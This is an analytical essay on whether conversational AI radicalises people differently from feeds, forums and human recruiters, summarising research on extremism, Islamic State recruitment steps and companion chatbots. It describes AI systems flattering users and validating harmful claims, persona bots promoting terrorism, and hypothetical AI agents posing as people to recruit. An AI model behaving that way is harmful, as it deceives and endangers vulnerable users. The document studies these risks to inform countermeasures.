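# Would conversational AI radicalise people differently from feeds and forums?

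## Radicalisation and the four channels compared

Radicalisation is the process of coming to hold extremist beliefs and, in some cases, to support or commit violence for them. Friends, preachers, books and television have played a part, as has the internet since at least the mid-1990s, when neo-Nazis founded the message board Stormfront. Much of the research has focused on three channels. A feed is a stream of posts or videos that a ranking algorithm chooses for each user. A forum is a message board or group chat where members talk to one another. A recruiter is a person who builds a one-to-one relationship with someone, online or face to face, to bring them into an extremist cause. Chatbots, which are programs that converse in ordinary language, are a fourth, much newer channel.

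Which older channel a chatbot most resembles affects which countermeasures are likely to work. Removing extremist videos helps if people radicalise by watching them, but much less if they radicalise because somebody attentive has won their trust. In that case, it makes more sense to look at the relationship: how long it has lasted, whom else the person still talks to, and whether the conversation has turned to taking action.

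### Belief and action

Scholars have no agreed definition of extremism, as Lavie-Driver and van der Linden (2025) note in *Social media, AI, and the rise of extremism during intergroup conflict*. Researchers who need a measure often ask about violence instead, such as by asking whether terrorism in defence of a cause can be right. Belief outcomes are changes in what people think, while behaviour outcomes are changes in what they do, such as joining a group or attacking someone. In their review of existing studies, *What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes?*, Wolfowicz, Hasisi and Weisburd (2022) count a stated willingness to use violence as belief and only actual involvement in violence as behaviour.

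*Understanding Political Radicalization* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2017) separates radical opinion from radical action and describes each as a pyramid. The opinion pyramid has people who do not care about the cause at its base, followed by sympathisers, then people who justify violence for the cause, and at the top people who feel a personal moral duty to take up violence. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing, through activists who stay within the law and radicals who break it, to terrorists who target civilians. People can skip levels, and their level on one pyramid does not determine their level on the other. The two are kept separate because most people with radical ideas never act on them (99 per cent, by McCauley and Moskalenko's estimate), and some people join in violence without holding those ideas, for example out of love for a comrade or a wish for status.

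Moskalenko and McCauley (2021) give a worked example in *QAnon*. QAnon is a conspiracy theory about a satanic cabal that controls governments and the media. In a poll from late 2020, 17 per cent of American adults, or an estimated 36 million people, endorsed its central claim. By late February 2021, researchers had counted 56 QAnon followers who had committed ideologically motivated crimes, including the storming of the US Capitol, which is fewer than two per million believers. This rate is rough, because agreeing with one survey item is not the same as following QAnon, and some offenders had probably not yet been identified. But even with a tenth as many believers and ten times as many offenders, the rate would be below two in ten thousand.

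*Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* (Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues, 2021), which pooled 127 studies of risk factors, also puts the share of people with radical beliefs who turn to violence below 1 per cent. Wolfowicz and colleagues see a closer link between belief and action than McCauley and Moskalenko do, however, and think radical beliefs probably underlie almost all terrorist acts. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because attackers are so rare in the population that most of them can hold extremist beliefs while hardly any believers attack. Evidence that a chatbot changes beliefs is therefore relevant to violence, but it falls far short of showing that the chatbot causes any.

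### How each channel works

Most widely used platforms order their feeds by a mix of engagement measures, such as likes, shares, comments and viewing time, according to *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026). Meta, which owns Facebook, says its system gathers the posts a user could see, draws on thousands of signals about the user, the post and its author, predicts how the user will react, and combines the predictions into a score that sets the order. Meta also uses surveys that ask users whether posts were worth their time, and it lowers the ranking of posts that its models flag as problematic.

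X, formerly Twitter, has published enough of its code for outsiders to follow the arithmetic. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, give the score as

S = Σ wₖpₖ

where pₖ is the predicted probability that the user reacts in way k (a like, a repost, a reply) and wₖ is the weight that the company gives to that reaction. In the 2023 version a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. Take an invented meme with a 1 per cent chance of a reply, 5 per cent of a repost and 20 per cent of a like. Leaving other reactions aside, it scores 0.135 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.285. An invented essay with chances of 2, 1 and 5 per cent scores 0.305 and appears above the meme. In August 2026 X published a reply weight of 5.0. If the other two weights stay as they were, the meme now scores 0.20 and the essay 0.135, and the order reverses. The user's beliefs appear nowhere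 in the sum. They matter only in so far as they help to predict the next click.

On a forum, the influence comes from other members. Anyone can read Stormfront's boards, but most sub-forums let only accepted members post. In *From Echo Chambers to Digital Campfires*, Törnberg and Törnberg collected about 10.2 million Stormfront posts written by some 355,000 users over two decades. They liken the forum to a campfire, where people build a shared identity and a shared enemy by talking, and where taking part seems to matter more than the content of the messages. Opposing views do reach Stormfront, and members regularly argue against them, which helps keep the members active.

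Newcomers to any forum have to learn how to behave. *Modeling Group Socialization in Online Communities* (2026) lists formal rules, sanctions and volunteer moderators as means by which a few senior members can shape many new ones. *A Lexicon for Studying Radicalization in Incel Communities* (Klein and Golbeck, 2024) describes a harsher form of this learning among incels ("involuntary celibates"), men who gather online around a misogynistic ideology and write in a private vocabulary that outsiders struggle to read. Newcomers see that hateful and violent posts win approval. Klein and Golbeck suggest that some men may start by performing extremism to keep their online friends and end up believing it, a possibility they leave for later research to test.

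A recruiter works on one person at a time. *Tailored Online Interventions* (Berger, 2015) followed about 1,600 Twitter accounts in and around the English-language network of the Islamic State, the jihadist group that then held parts of Syria and Iraq. Either side could make the first contact. Supporters then surrounded the target with attention, many of them posting 50 or 60 times a day, so that the target could find company at any hour. They urged the target to distrust non-Muslims and mainstream Muslims, moved the conversation to private or encrypted messages, and looked for the action the target was most likely to take, whether spreading propaganda, emigrating or carrying out an attack. Few worked alone, and a relationship that got past first contact often involved four or five people with formal ties to the group. Berger could observe only the public part of this process, and says the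 real work of recruitment happened in private.

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge quantities of text to produce plausible next words. Each reply depends on the conversation so far, so the user's words help to shape it. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are designed for many tasks. Companies sell companion chatbots such as Replika, Nomi and Character.ai as friends or partners. The two types are becoming less distinct, according to *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026), a study from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism. General-purpose chatbots now offer customisable personalities and lasting memory, and many people confide in them whatever the developer intended.

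Memory here means a feature that carries details from one conversation into later ones, such as a name, a divorce or a grudge against a manager. A persona is a character, with a name and a manner of speaking, that the chatbot keeps up. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. It can arise when a company trains a system to give answers that users like, and OpenAI once withdrew a version of GPT-4o because of it. A chatbot can be warm without being sycophantic. Emotional validation acknowledges a feeling ("that sounds humiliating"), while uncritical validation affirms a harmful claim without challenge ("you're right, they planned it"). The worry is greatest in a closed loop, a long private exchange in which no third person can object.

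In their typical forms the channels compare as follows.

| | Feed | Forum | Recruiter | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts contact? | The user opens the app; the algorithm picks the posts | The user, who may have to apply to join | Either side | Nearly always the user; some companion apps also send messages first |
| Does it reply? | No, though other users may | Yes, many members | Yes, one person or a small team | Yes, at once and at any hour |
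| Does it remember? | It stores clicks, views and other behaviour | Through old threads and long-standing members | Yes, including confidences | The current conversation; earlier ones if it has a memory feature |
| Does it have a goal? | Predicted engagement, not a cause | Members have their own, often including the cause | Yes, to win the person for the cause | The developer's aims, such as satisfied users; no extremist cause unless someone builds one in |
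| Does it offer a group? | Indirectly, through the accounts it shows | Yes | Usually | No, only its own company |
| Can it ask for a deed? | Only through posts written for many readers | Yes, mostly in general terms | Yes, fitted to the person | It can produce such a request, though mainstream developers try to prevent it |
| Who else can see it? | Many people see the posts; only the platform sees the user's own selection | Other members, often any reader | Few people, once the talk moves to private messages | Usually only the company |

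In the table, a chatbot shares the most features with a recruiter. It replies, it may remember earlier conversations, and hardly anyone else is listening. But it lacks a cause and comrades, and counting shared features can't show how much those matter. Extremists could supply the cause, and Lavie-Driver and van der Linden warn that they could use chatbots as recruiters on a large scale, but comrades are harder to supply. If people join extremist movements mainly to belong somewhere, a chatbot is less like a recruiter than the table makes it seem.

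### What each answer predicts

If a chatbot works as content does, it radicalises users through the claims they read and come to believe. Someone who reads the same arguments on a static page, equally well tailored to them, should then change their mind about as much as someone who has the conversation. The more extremist material the chatbot produces, the more users should change, and a chatbot that produces none should do little harm, however fond of it the user becomes. Switching off its memory or persona should make little difference. Any change should show up mainly in beliefs.

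If a chatbot works as a recruiter does, the same words would influence a user more coming from a chatbot they have confided in for months than from one they first opened that morning. Memory and personas would strengthen the effect. Users would withdraw from other people, or talk to them less frankly, as their beliefs hardened. Conversations would drift from grievance towards what the user might do about it, and records of real cases would show people turning to the chatbot when deciding whether to act. A filter against extremist claims would leave much of the danger in place.

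A forum-like effect would need an audience. A user alone with a chatbot has no other members to impress and no standing to gain, so this effect should be weak unless the user takes the conversation to other people. The effects might also be mixed, with chatbots changing many users' beliefs much as an article does, but affecting the behaviour only of the rare user who treats one as a confidant.

Some observations are consistent with every answer. For example, one would expect an attacker's chat log to be full of extremist talk whether the chatbot radicalised them or they already held those ideas when they began using it.

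### Selection effects, units and methods

That ambiguity is an example of a selection effect, in which a channel is linked to extremism because people already inclined to extremism seek it out. If 100 people in a population of 10,000 were extremists, and 50 of them joined a new forum along with 50 other people, half of the forum's members would be extremists, compared with about one in 200 of everyone else, even if the forum changed nobody's views. Lavie-Driver and van der Linden describe a survey of some 6,000 people in Arab countries in which those who followed political news online were more likely to support the Islamic State. They may have become sympathetic by going online or gone online because they were already sympathetic, and each could reinforce the other. The same doubt applies to loneliness among users of companion chatbots, which may be a reason for downloading one as much as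 a result of using it.

Random assignment removes the problem because exposure no longer depends on people's inclinations. Experimenters often report their results in standard deviations. The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely answers are spread, and gives studies that use different questionnaires a common unit. If people rate their support for a cause from 0 to 100 and the SD is 20 points, an effect of 0.1 SD is a shift of 2 points. If answers follow a bell curve, that shift moves the average person from the middle of the original group to ahead of about 54 per cent of it. A shift of 0.5 SD moves that person ahead of about 69 per cent.

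Only 4 of the 53 studies in the 2022 review by Wolfowicz and colleagues were experiments. In those, exposure to media that theorists link to radicalisation raised radical belief by 0.08 SD, with a margin of error that includes zero. In the observational studies, passive exposure to radical content online had a correlation of 0.24 with radical belief. That is equivalent to a difference of about 0.5 SD between two groups of equal size, six times the experimental effect. The gap may be partly real, since years of viewing should have more effect than one sitting, but it is probably also partly selection, where people who already hold radical beliefs seek out radical content. Studies that survey people only once cannot separate the two.

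The channels are also hard to compare because researchers have mostly studied each in its own way. For feeds, they audit recommendations, track panels of users, and switch real users to a different ranking. For forums, they analyse millions of posts. Evidence on recruiters comes largely from court files and interviews, and McCauley and Moskalenko complain that most research on terrorists works backwards from known offenders and seldom compares them with peaceful radicals of the same cause. It would be unethical to run a trial in which recruiters groomed randomly chosen volunteers. Evidence on chatbots comes from short experiments, a small number of real cases, and tests with simulated users, in which a tester or a program plays a person with extremist leanings. Multi-turn tests, which score a whole conversation rather than single replies, are more informative, but even they measure what the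 chatbot writes, not how it affects the people who read it.

Recruiters seem more powerful than feeds partly because the case files on recruiters cover people they won over, while the samples for feeds include everyone who scrolls. A fair comparison would also need the people who answered a recruiter's message, chatted for a week and lost interest.

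## Three theories of how a chatbot could radicalise someone

Writers who worry that chatbots could radicalise people disagree about how it would happen. Some expect extremists to build chatbots that recruit, and others expect a large amount of propaganda better tailored to each reader. A third group thinks an ordinary commercial chatbot could radicalise someone with no extremist involved. All of them argue mainly from how the technology works, because there are few known cases. Sociologists studied recruitment decades before chatbots, and their findings offer a way to check these arguments.

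### The chatbot as recruiter

In *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (2025), Jonathan Hall, the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, lists seven kinds of terrorist harm that could come from generative AI and calls radicalisation by chatbot the most difficult problem among them. Hall found that "terrorist chatbots" were already on offer as fun or satire, and that they readily promoted terrorism. Kye Allen's *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?* (2025) describes one of Hall's trials, in which a Character.ai persona called Abu Mohammad al-Adna tried to recruit him. The persona's creator had described it as a senior Islamic State commander.

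Hall argues that such bots should be taken seriously because they are patient, friendly and always available. They can also refer back to earlier remarks, so talking to one easily feels like talking to a friend or mentor. An extremist message board is noisy by comparison. Large numbers of bots could simulate a network of supporters. Hall also mentions a theory that bots could gauge people's moods or give them questionnaires, then pass promising candidates to human recruiters.

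Kenneth Yeo, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, adds an argument about labour in *When AI Agents Recruit* (2026). His example is Muhammad Wanndy Mohamed Jedi, a Malaysian who went to Syria to fight for the Islamic State and recruited other Malaysians through Facebook and Telegram. Wanndy presented himself as a religious authority but dealt with followers informally, and his influence reportedly helped to radicalise people involved in a 2016 attack on a bar in Selangor. The American neo-Nazi Tom Metzger won over young men in the 1970s by building personal relationships with them. This kind of work takes a lot of a recruiter's time, and the Islamic State supporters whom Berger followed seldom did it alone.

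Yeo thinks AI agents could take over much of this work. An agent is a system that breaks a goal into steps, uses software tools to carry them out, and can share the steps with other agents. Yeo's "agentic proselytiser" would look for vulnerable people, approach them under invented identities, keep up a personal conversation with each, and steer them into private extremist groups. The human recruiter could then concentrate on strategy.

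Yeo doubts that this would change the process of radicalisation much. The worry is that software could hold far more conversations than a human recruiter. Suppose a recruiter can keep 20 conversations going and wins over 1 person in 100, which gives 0.2 recruits per round. Software that succeeds a tenth as often but holds 20,000 conversations gains 20 recruits, a hundred times as many. These figures are invented, and they ignore the accounts that platforms would detect and delete, but a bot could still matter a good deal even if it were a poor recruiter.

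There is little sign of such bots so far. Hall knew of no chatbot designed for terrorist radicalisation, and Yeo finds no evidence of organised use. In September 2025 the FBI's director, Kash Patel, told a Senate committee that people in nihilistic online communities were releasing chatbots because they worked faster than humans. Allen (2025) notes in *You Talkin’ to Me?* that no information about the investigations Patel was describing is public.

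The technical means exist. Criminals already have chatbots for fraud and hacking, and Allen found a Character.ai persona of the far-right philosopher Julius Evola that recommended an Australian neo-Nazi group as a place to start, though there is no evidence that a real extremist made it. The larger obstacle is that the user normally has to find the bot and then keep the conversation on extremism. Hall observes that even a bot without safety restrictions mostly follows the user's lead, and that an Osama bin Laden persona will give a lemon sponge recipe to anyone who asks. If Yeo's agents could pass as people on social media, users would not have to find them. Yeo considers credible first contact important enough to propose banning AI agents from making it.

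### The chatbot as better propaganda

*Intelligent Systems, Vulnerable Minds* (Kunst, Obaidi and colleagues, 2026) places chatbots in a longer process that begins with the feed. It distinguishes curation, in which an algorithm chooses among existing posts, from creation, in which generative AI makes new ones. Extremist groups used to depend on a limited supply of propaganda and sent much the same message to everyone. Generative AI removes that limit and can fit each message to a reader's personality, values and politics. Recommendation algorithms then show these messages to the people most likely to respond.

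The framework has four stages. The first is exposure, in which someone comes across extreme or nearly extreme material, often without looking for it. Material just inside the range of views the person already tolerates works best, because anything further out tends to provoke rejection. Repetition then makes the ideas familiar, and people tend to like and believe what is familiar. Generative AI can supply this material. The Islamic State has broadcast bulletins with AI-generated newsreaders, and al-Qaeda affiliates have run workshops on using language models for propaganda. Swarms of automated accounts could also like and repost such material until ranking algorithms promote it.

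Reinforcement, the second stage, turns curiosity into conviction. The person joins like-minded groups, sees fewer objections, and takes the number of people who agree as a sign that the belief is correct. Generative AI can add false evidence, such as a deepfake video of an official admitting to a conspiracy. It can also supply a chatbot that argues for the belief and many fake users who appear to agree.

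At the third stage, group integration, Kunst and colleagues expect that people will soon be able to get the rewards of group membership, such as validation and certainty, from AI companions and bots, which they call "synthetic sociality". This would undermine a basic assumption of older theories, that social influence needs a human source. In a small number of cases, the first three stages together lead to the fourth, violent action. Generative AI might also help someone plan an attack. Hall, who treats this separately from radicalisation, expected any gains to be incremental and to matter most to people acting alone.

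People can move back and forth between the stages or drop out. Milan Obaidi, quoted in the University of Copenhagen's *Artificial intelligence may accelerate the path to radicalisation* (2026), says that AI "does not create radicalisation out of the blue" but can amplify what already influences people at risk. Kunst and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for their framework is uneven. They regard the persuasiveness of language models as well established, but they treat swarms that fake a consensus as a forecast and say the effect of generative AI on radicalisation to violence still needs testing.

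Hall points out that extremely persuasive propaganda already exists, such as the imagery far-right extremists use to honour past attackers as "saints", and that a great deal of harmful material circulates online but little terrorism results. This is a reason to doubt that the supply of propaganda was ever the main constraint. Hall adds that a glut of machine-made propaganda may put people off, and that groups such as al-Qaeda, which prize authentic messages from their leaders, may not want it. If extremists already had enough propaganda, the theory depends on whether a message tailored to one reader persuades that reader much more than a good message written for everybody.

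In reply to studies that find little effect on the average user, Kunst and colleagues argue that violent extremism is so rare that a technology could leave the average unchanged and still badly affect a few vulnerable people. This is arithmetically correct, but it makes the theory hard to refute with ordinary samples. A proper test would have to follow people who were already at risk.

### The chatbot as a mirror

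Allen thinks a "self-created accomplice" is a more likely danger in the near term than a recruiting bot. He means an ordinary chatbot that a lonely or unstable user gradually draws into their own obsessions. He compares such chatbots to books and films. John Hinckley shot President Reagan to impress the actress Jodie Foster after becoming obsessed with *Taxi Driver*, and Mark David Chapman, who murdered John Lennon, identified with the hero of *The Catcher in the Rye*. Huge numbers of people had enjoyed the same works and harmed nobody. Unlike a film or book, a chatbot changes its replies in response to what the user writes, and those replies can move towards the user's delusions.

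Allen concludes that radicalisation by chatbot, though exceedingly rare, is far more likely than violence inspired by a film. He gives no rate for either, so this is a judgement about mechanisms. Many people also chat with personas of serial killers and school shooters on Character.ai. Allen attributes this largely to curiosity and a taste for the macabre, and sees no general link between it and violence.

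Allen presents the mirror as an alternative to Hall's terrorist chatbot, but Hall's position is broader. Hall wanted to avoid a "purely instrumental approach", in which terrorists use technology to recruit unwary people, because many young people go looking for extremes themselves. He describes a closed loop that could form around lonely and unhappy users. His one real example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who took a crossbow to Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the Queen. Chail had been talking to a virtual girlfriend, not a terrorist persona. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) concludes that limiting terrorists' access to AI cannot prevent exchanges between a lone actor and a chatbot, because they don't require any known terrorist to use AI.

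Varga (2026), in *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot*, turns this into a distinction between an instrument and an environment. An instrument is something a person uses to do harm, so stopping that person stops the harm. An environment is more like "a room someone walks into" that affects how they think, and it would go on doing so if every extremist disappeared. Varga proposes five mechanisms:

- Sycophantic validation: the user meets less of the resistance that family and friends would put up.
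- Parasocial bonding: the user grows attached to the chatbot. Varga compares this to the way an intelligence officer handles a source, by building rapport through confidences, finding weaknesses, reinforcing a worldview and gradually isolating the person.
- Incremental normalisation: each session starts where the last one ended, so an extreme remark that goes unchallenged becomes the baseline for the next.
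- Invisibility: the conversation takes place where relatives, the public and counter-terrorism officers can't see it.
- Perceived autonomy of beliefs: the chatbot returns the user's own language and reasoning, so the resulting beliefs feel self-made. Programmes that work by discrediting an outside influence then have nothing to discredit. Varga thinks this mechanism may matter most in practice.

Varga founded a firm that makes software for monitoring conversations between people and AI, so he has a commercial interest in the problem. He is fairly open about the limits of his evidence. Some of the mechanisms rest on documented properties of AI systems, while others apply older ideas about radicalisation to AI by analogy. He accepts that his cases do not prove a single causal pathway, and that in several of them the attacker used a chatbot mainly to get technical information.

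The argument about invisibility is weaker than it first appears. Varga says that the process was at least partly observable in every radicalisation case that anyone disrupted. That must be true, because nobody can disrupt a case that nobody has noticed, so we can infer little from it about how many older cases were just as hidden. Secrecy removes the chance that somebody will object, but it doesn't change a person's mind by itself.

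Dukić and colleagues go further and call conversational AI a "qualitatively unique and novel environment", distinct from both social media and extremist communities. Their main reason is the closed loop, in which the user and the system build an interpretation of events together. The user might run into extremist ideas while asking about politics, ask for confirmation of something they already believe, or look for reassurance when close to acting. A company can bring this about by accident when it designs a chatbot to keep users and build rapport.

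The Institute for Strategic Dialogue had already concluded from earlier research that one-to-one interaction matters more to radicalisation than broad exposure to violent extremist content. That supports studying chatbots closely, but it also makes them seem less unusual, because a private conversation with a recruiter is also one-to-one, with no peer there to disagree. The new study tested ten chatbots but no feeds or forums, so its claim that chatbots are a distinct environment rests on how they are structured rather than on a measured difference. The clearest novelty is that a person can now have something like a conversation with a recruiter without anyone trying to recruit them.

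### Why personal ties recruit

Much of the evidence that people join movements through relationships comes from research on nonviolent movements. In the early 1960s the sociologists John Lofland and Rodney Stark observed a small religious sect on the American West Coast that expected the world to be transformed within a few years. In *Becoming a World-Saver* (1965) they found that converts often became fond of a member before they accepted the doctrine, and that conversion was largely a matter of coming to share the opinions of one's friends.

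Their model has seven conditions. Four concern the person: lasting strain, a habit of looking for religious solutions, active searching, and a turning point such as a move or a lost job. The other three concern relationships: a bond with a member, weak or neutralised ties to people outside the group, and intensive contact with the group. The last condition separated "verbal converts", who professed the belief, from "total converts", who also committed their lives to it. This distinction resembles the one between belief and behaviour outcomes.

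In *Social Networks and Social Movements* (1980), David Snow, Louis Zurcher and Sheldon Ekland-Olson asked why some people join a movement when others with similar views do not. They found that most movements they examined recruited mainly through people the recruits already knew. People were more likely to join if they had a link to a member, and also if they had no other ties pulling them away. The Hare Krishna movement was an exception. It expected members to cut their outside ties, which left them few friends to bring in, and it recruited largely among strangers in public places. A movement can therefore form ties with people it doesn't already know, as a friendly chatbot would have to do.

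Doug McAdam's *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986) studies applicants to the 1964 Freedom Summer project, which brought volunteers, most of them white students from the North, to Mississippi to register Black voters despite a serious risk of violence. McAdam compared applicants who went with those who withdrew after the organisers had accepted them. Both groups strongly supported the cause, but those who went had more close ties to other participants and belonged to more organisations. Obligation is a plausible reason, since it's hard to stay at home after promising close friends that you'll come.

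A sect and a civil rights campaign are poor stand-ins for a terrorist group in most respects, and their members had no reason to hide from the police. But the studies identify specific effects of relationships, and we can check whether a chatbot could have each of them.

### What a chatbot can and cannot supply

| What draws people in | Ordinary chatbot | Bot built by extremists | What would still be missing |
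|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and affection | Attention and affirmation at any hour | The same, with a purpose | Approval that the user has to earn |
| Weak ties to outsiders | May take up time the user would spend with others | Could also urge the user to distrust friends and family | Any hold over the user's life offline |
| A tie to a member | None | Could introduce the user to real members | The members, unless humans take over |
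| Intensive contact with a group | Long contact with one program | Several personas could pose as a group | Shared work and shared danger |
| Obligation to comrades | Little, since the user can close the app | Some, if the user takes the bots for people | Anyone whom a withdrawal would let down |
| A cause | None of its own | Yes | Little |

An ordinary chatbot does best on the first row. If affection often comes before belief, constant attention could matter even when the chatbot never argues for anything. But its approval carries less weight than a comrade's, which counts partly because the comrade could withdraw it. A recruiter who vouches for an unreliable newcomer may also lose standing in the group. A chatbot has no reputation to lose, and users have none to lose with it, so they can announce a plan and then drop it without embarrassment.

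Extremists could fairly easily give a chatbot the cause it otherwise lacks. Allen points to Arya, a chatbot from the far-right platform Gab that has produced conspiracy theories and antisemitic tirades. A chatbot with a fixed cause could bring the conversation back to it, whereas an ordinary one would follow the user to another subject. It could also suggest an action to take. Agents of the kind Yeo describes could contact people first.

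In the theory that Hall mentions, a bot passes users on to human recruiters, who would provide the comrades that a bot alone does not. The bot would serve as a first acquaintance, and a real group would take over from there. This would save recruiters a great deal of time, but investigators would again have people to look for.

Some of a recruiter's appeal is also hard for a chatbot to copy. Wanndy had gone to Syria to fight, which a bot can only claim to have done. Followers who want proof, or who fear they are talking to the police, may ask for a meeting or for someone they know to vouch for the recruiter.

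Deception could narrow this gap. Obligation depends on whom the user believes they would be letting down, so a user who takes five invented personas for five friends might feel bound to all of them. The "synthetic sociality" described by Kunst and colleagues would have its strongest effect here, though this remains a conjecture. Users can also deceive themselves. People readily attribute understanding and intentions to a machine that produces fluent language, a tendency known as the ELIZA effect after an early chatbot. At the extreme, Chail came to believe that his companion was an angel. A person in that state might feel loyalty to an ordinary commercial product, even if no extremist had designed it to inspire that loyalty.

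The lack of comrades also matters less for people who never join anything. Hall (2026), in *The Terrorism Acts in 2024*, counts 52 lone-actor attacks in the West in 2024, up from 32 the year before, and notes that terrorist groups have mostly inspired recent attacks in Great Britain without taking a direct part. The sociological research is therefore strongest as evidence against the idea that chatbots could recruit for extremist organisations, and weaker against Allen's mirror, which needs only one user. Even there, McAdam's comparison gives some reason to expect that most people who come to believe in violence by talking alone with a chatbot would not commit it, because nobody would be waiting for them to turn up.

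## What the histories of extremists show about recruiters, friends and the internet

Most of the evidence on recruiters comes from the histories of known extremists, which record who introduced them to the cause, what they read and whom they talked to. Several histories also record what they did online, which allows some comparison between recruiters, friends and the internet.

### Joining with friends and relatives

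The psychiatrist Marc Sageman gathered biographies of 172 jihadists for *Understanding Terror Networks* (2004). Their friendships often predated their involvement in jihad, and most joined in small groups of friends and relatives, which Sageman called the "bunch of guys" pattern. The group gave its members emotional support and a shared identity, which could appeal to someone who felt alienated. *Recruitment and Mobilisation for the Islamist Militant Movement in Europe* (2008), a King's College London report for the European Commission, also gives less weight to preachers who win over strangers. By then, little open recruitment took place at mosques, radical imams had lost some of their influence, and activists had become the "engines" of recruitment.

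Recruiters who need secrecy have reason to prefer people they know, because a long-standing friend is unlikely to be a police informer. *The recruiter's dilemma*, a study of how rebel groups find and screen members without getting caught, opens with advice from a jihadist forum in 2006 to present the cause to someone you trust. Friends may therefore appear so often in the histories partly because they are safe to approach, and not only because they are persuasive. A chatbot can't be arrested, so it has no need to screen the people it talks to. But if people are persuaded because of the friendship itself, a chatbot would first have to become something like a friend.

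In Italy the ties could go back to childhood. Donatella della Porta's *The Activation of Militant Networks* (2013) begins with Prospero Gallinari, who helped found the Red Brigades, a left-wing armed group, in 1970. Gallinari grew up in a peasant family in Reggio Emilia, a city with a strong communist tradition, and at six he began listening to his grandfather's stories about the fight against fascism. At twelve he was selling a newspaper for young communists, and he was soon meeting comrades at the local party branch and among friends and neighbours. All this happened years before the Red Brigades existed. No single recruiter appears in the story, and a few months of conversation with a person or an AI would be a poor substitute for that upbringing. However, these details come from Gallinari's 2006 memoir, and a former militant has some reason to present his choices as the result of his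 upbringing.

The German evidence is more useful for comparing friends with the internet, because it covers a period when jihadist propaganda was easy to find online. About 700 Germans went to fight in Syria and Iraq between early 2012 and late 2015. Sean Reynolds's *German Foreign Fighters in Syria and Iraq* (2016) examines 99 of them and concludes that they mobilised mainly through people they already knew, within a nationwide, politically active network of Salafists, who follow a strict form of Sunni Islam. Reynolds found few verifiable cases of people radicalised purely through the internet. In *Social Network Analysis of German Foreign Fighters in Syria and Iraq*, Reynolds and Mohammed Hafez found modest support for poor integration into German society as an explanation, "meager support" for online radicalisation, and considerably more support for personal networks.

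A network diagram shows who knew whom, though, not how they influenced each other. Two friends may have watched videos together before they left, in which case both the propaganda and the friendship contributed. The 99 are also only about one in seven of those who travelled. If some of them became known because the authorities were already watching people around them, the sample would contain too many people with known connections.

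A more serious difficulty is the lack of a comparison group. Suppose that 100 people in a district of 10,000 joined a violent movement and that 70 of them had a friend in it. If 500 of the other 9,900 residents also had such a friend, then 12 per cent of people with a friend in the movement joined, against 0.3 per cent of people without one. But if 6,930 of the others (also 70 per cent) had such a friend, people with one were no more likely to join than people without one. The second case is unlikely for a small clandestine group, but a study of the 100 joiners alone could not rule it out.

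Newer work has the same problem when it covers only people who turned to violence. *Risk and protective factors in the radicalization process* (2025) finds that, in the cell behind the August 2017 attacks in Barcelona and Cambrils, factors pushing members towards radicalisation outweighed those that might have protected them. We can't tell from this how many other young men had the same balance of factors and never turned to violence.

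Social ties may also affect what committed extremists do. Among 224 Americans who plotted attacks at home for the Islamic State or tried to join it abroad between 2013 and 2020, those with large, close-knit networks and trusted associates were more likely to choose travel. Those without such networks tended to give up on travelling and plot an attack in the United States instead. Isolation may have made it harder to join an organisation while leaving an attack at home possible, which is a concern if chatbots appeal to isolated people.

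### The Islamic State's remote recruiters

The Islamic State showed that strangers could do from a distance some of what friends do to draw people into extremism. According to Berger's Senate testimony, *Social Media* (2015), US authorities took action in the first months of 2015 against at least 30 Americans for trying to join the group or for violence inspired by it. Social media had played a significant part in radicalising or recruiting all of them. Berger's *Tailored Online Interventions*, published later that year, breaks the process into steps.

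The first was to find someone. Supporters watched openly radical accounts and ordinary Muslim ones that posted religious quotations or marriage advice, looking for people who made anti-Western remarks. They might reply to a post about politics, a pet or a meal. Other targets approached the supporters, often after mainstream news coverage had made them curious. Supporters often just answered questions in a friendly way and waited for a better chance to preach. A chatbot could easily do this part, because it normally answers questions in a friendly way.

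Supporters then gave the target plenty of company and urged them to withdraw from everyone else, including by avoiding mosques where they might hear moderate views. Anti-Muslim users who abused people curious about the Islamic State sometimes helped recruiters unintentionally, by making their warnings about non-Muslims more believable. Twitter's suspensions made it harder for the group to broadcast propaganda, but people who returned with a new account often followed fewer accounts than before and no longer followed mainstream ones. Berger thinks suspending people who had only just begun to support the group openly may have sped up their isolation.

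The next step was to move to private messages, usually on encrypted services such as WhatsApp, Kik, Surespot or Telegram. Berger considers this move crucial. Many of the people who went on to act had made it, although many others who made it never acted. Investigators could treat it as a warning sign when a public conversation suddenly stopped or someone posted a username for another service. A conversation with a chatbot is private from the start, so investigators would have no similar move to notice.

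Finally, supporters tried to find out what the target was willing to do, and encouraged it. They generally preferred targets to emigrate, because the group wanted families and professionals as well as fighters for its new state. They suggested attacks at home to people who couldn't travel. There is circumstantial evidence that a recruiter who doubted a target's sincerity might also recommend acting alone, since this put the rest of the network at less risk.

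Elton Simpson's case shows how these steps could look in practice. In May 2015, Simpson and another gunman attacked a Prophet Muhammad drawing contest in Garland, Texas. Twitter had suspended one of Simpson's accounts, so Berger could not recover most of what Simpson wrote in the weeks before the attack, but many of the messages sent to him survived. Islamic State supporters in Simpson's network had been discussing the contest for weeks, and many posted links to its time and place. Hostile users also taunted Simpson about it. On 26 April, a supporter replied to a now-lost remark by Simpson with "You really have to do it!"

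Around 28 April, Simpson consulted an account called "End of Time Dreams", which offered to connect English speakers with Arabic-speaking dream interpreters. He had described a vision involving a man and a sword. He had also dreamed of a veiled woman looking at him from down the road, and according to people he knew online, he connected this dream with martyrdom. Berger suggests that such exchanges may have influenced him more than the open calls for violence. An interpreter can respond to something personal that the target has brought up, which a post written for thousands of readers cannot do. A chatbot can interpret a dream at any hour, but whether it would link the dream to martyrdom depends on how its developer has trained it and what the user asks.

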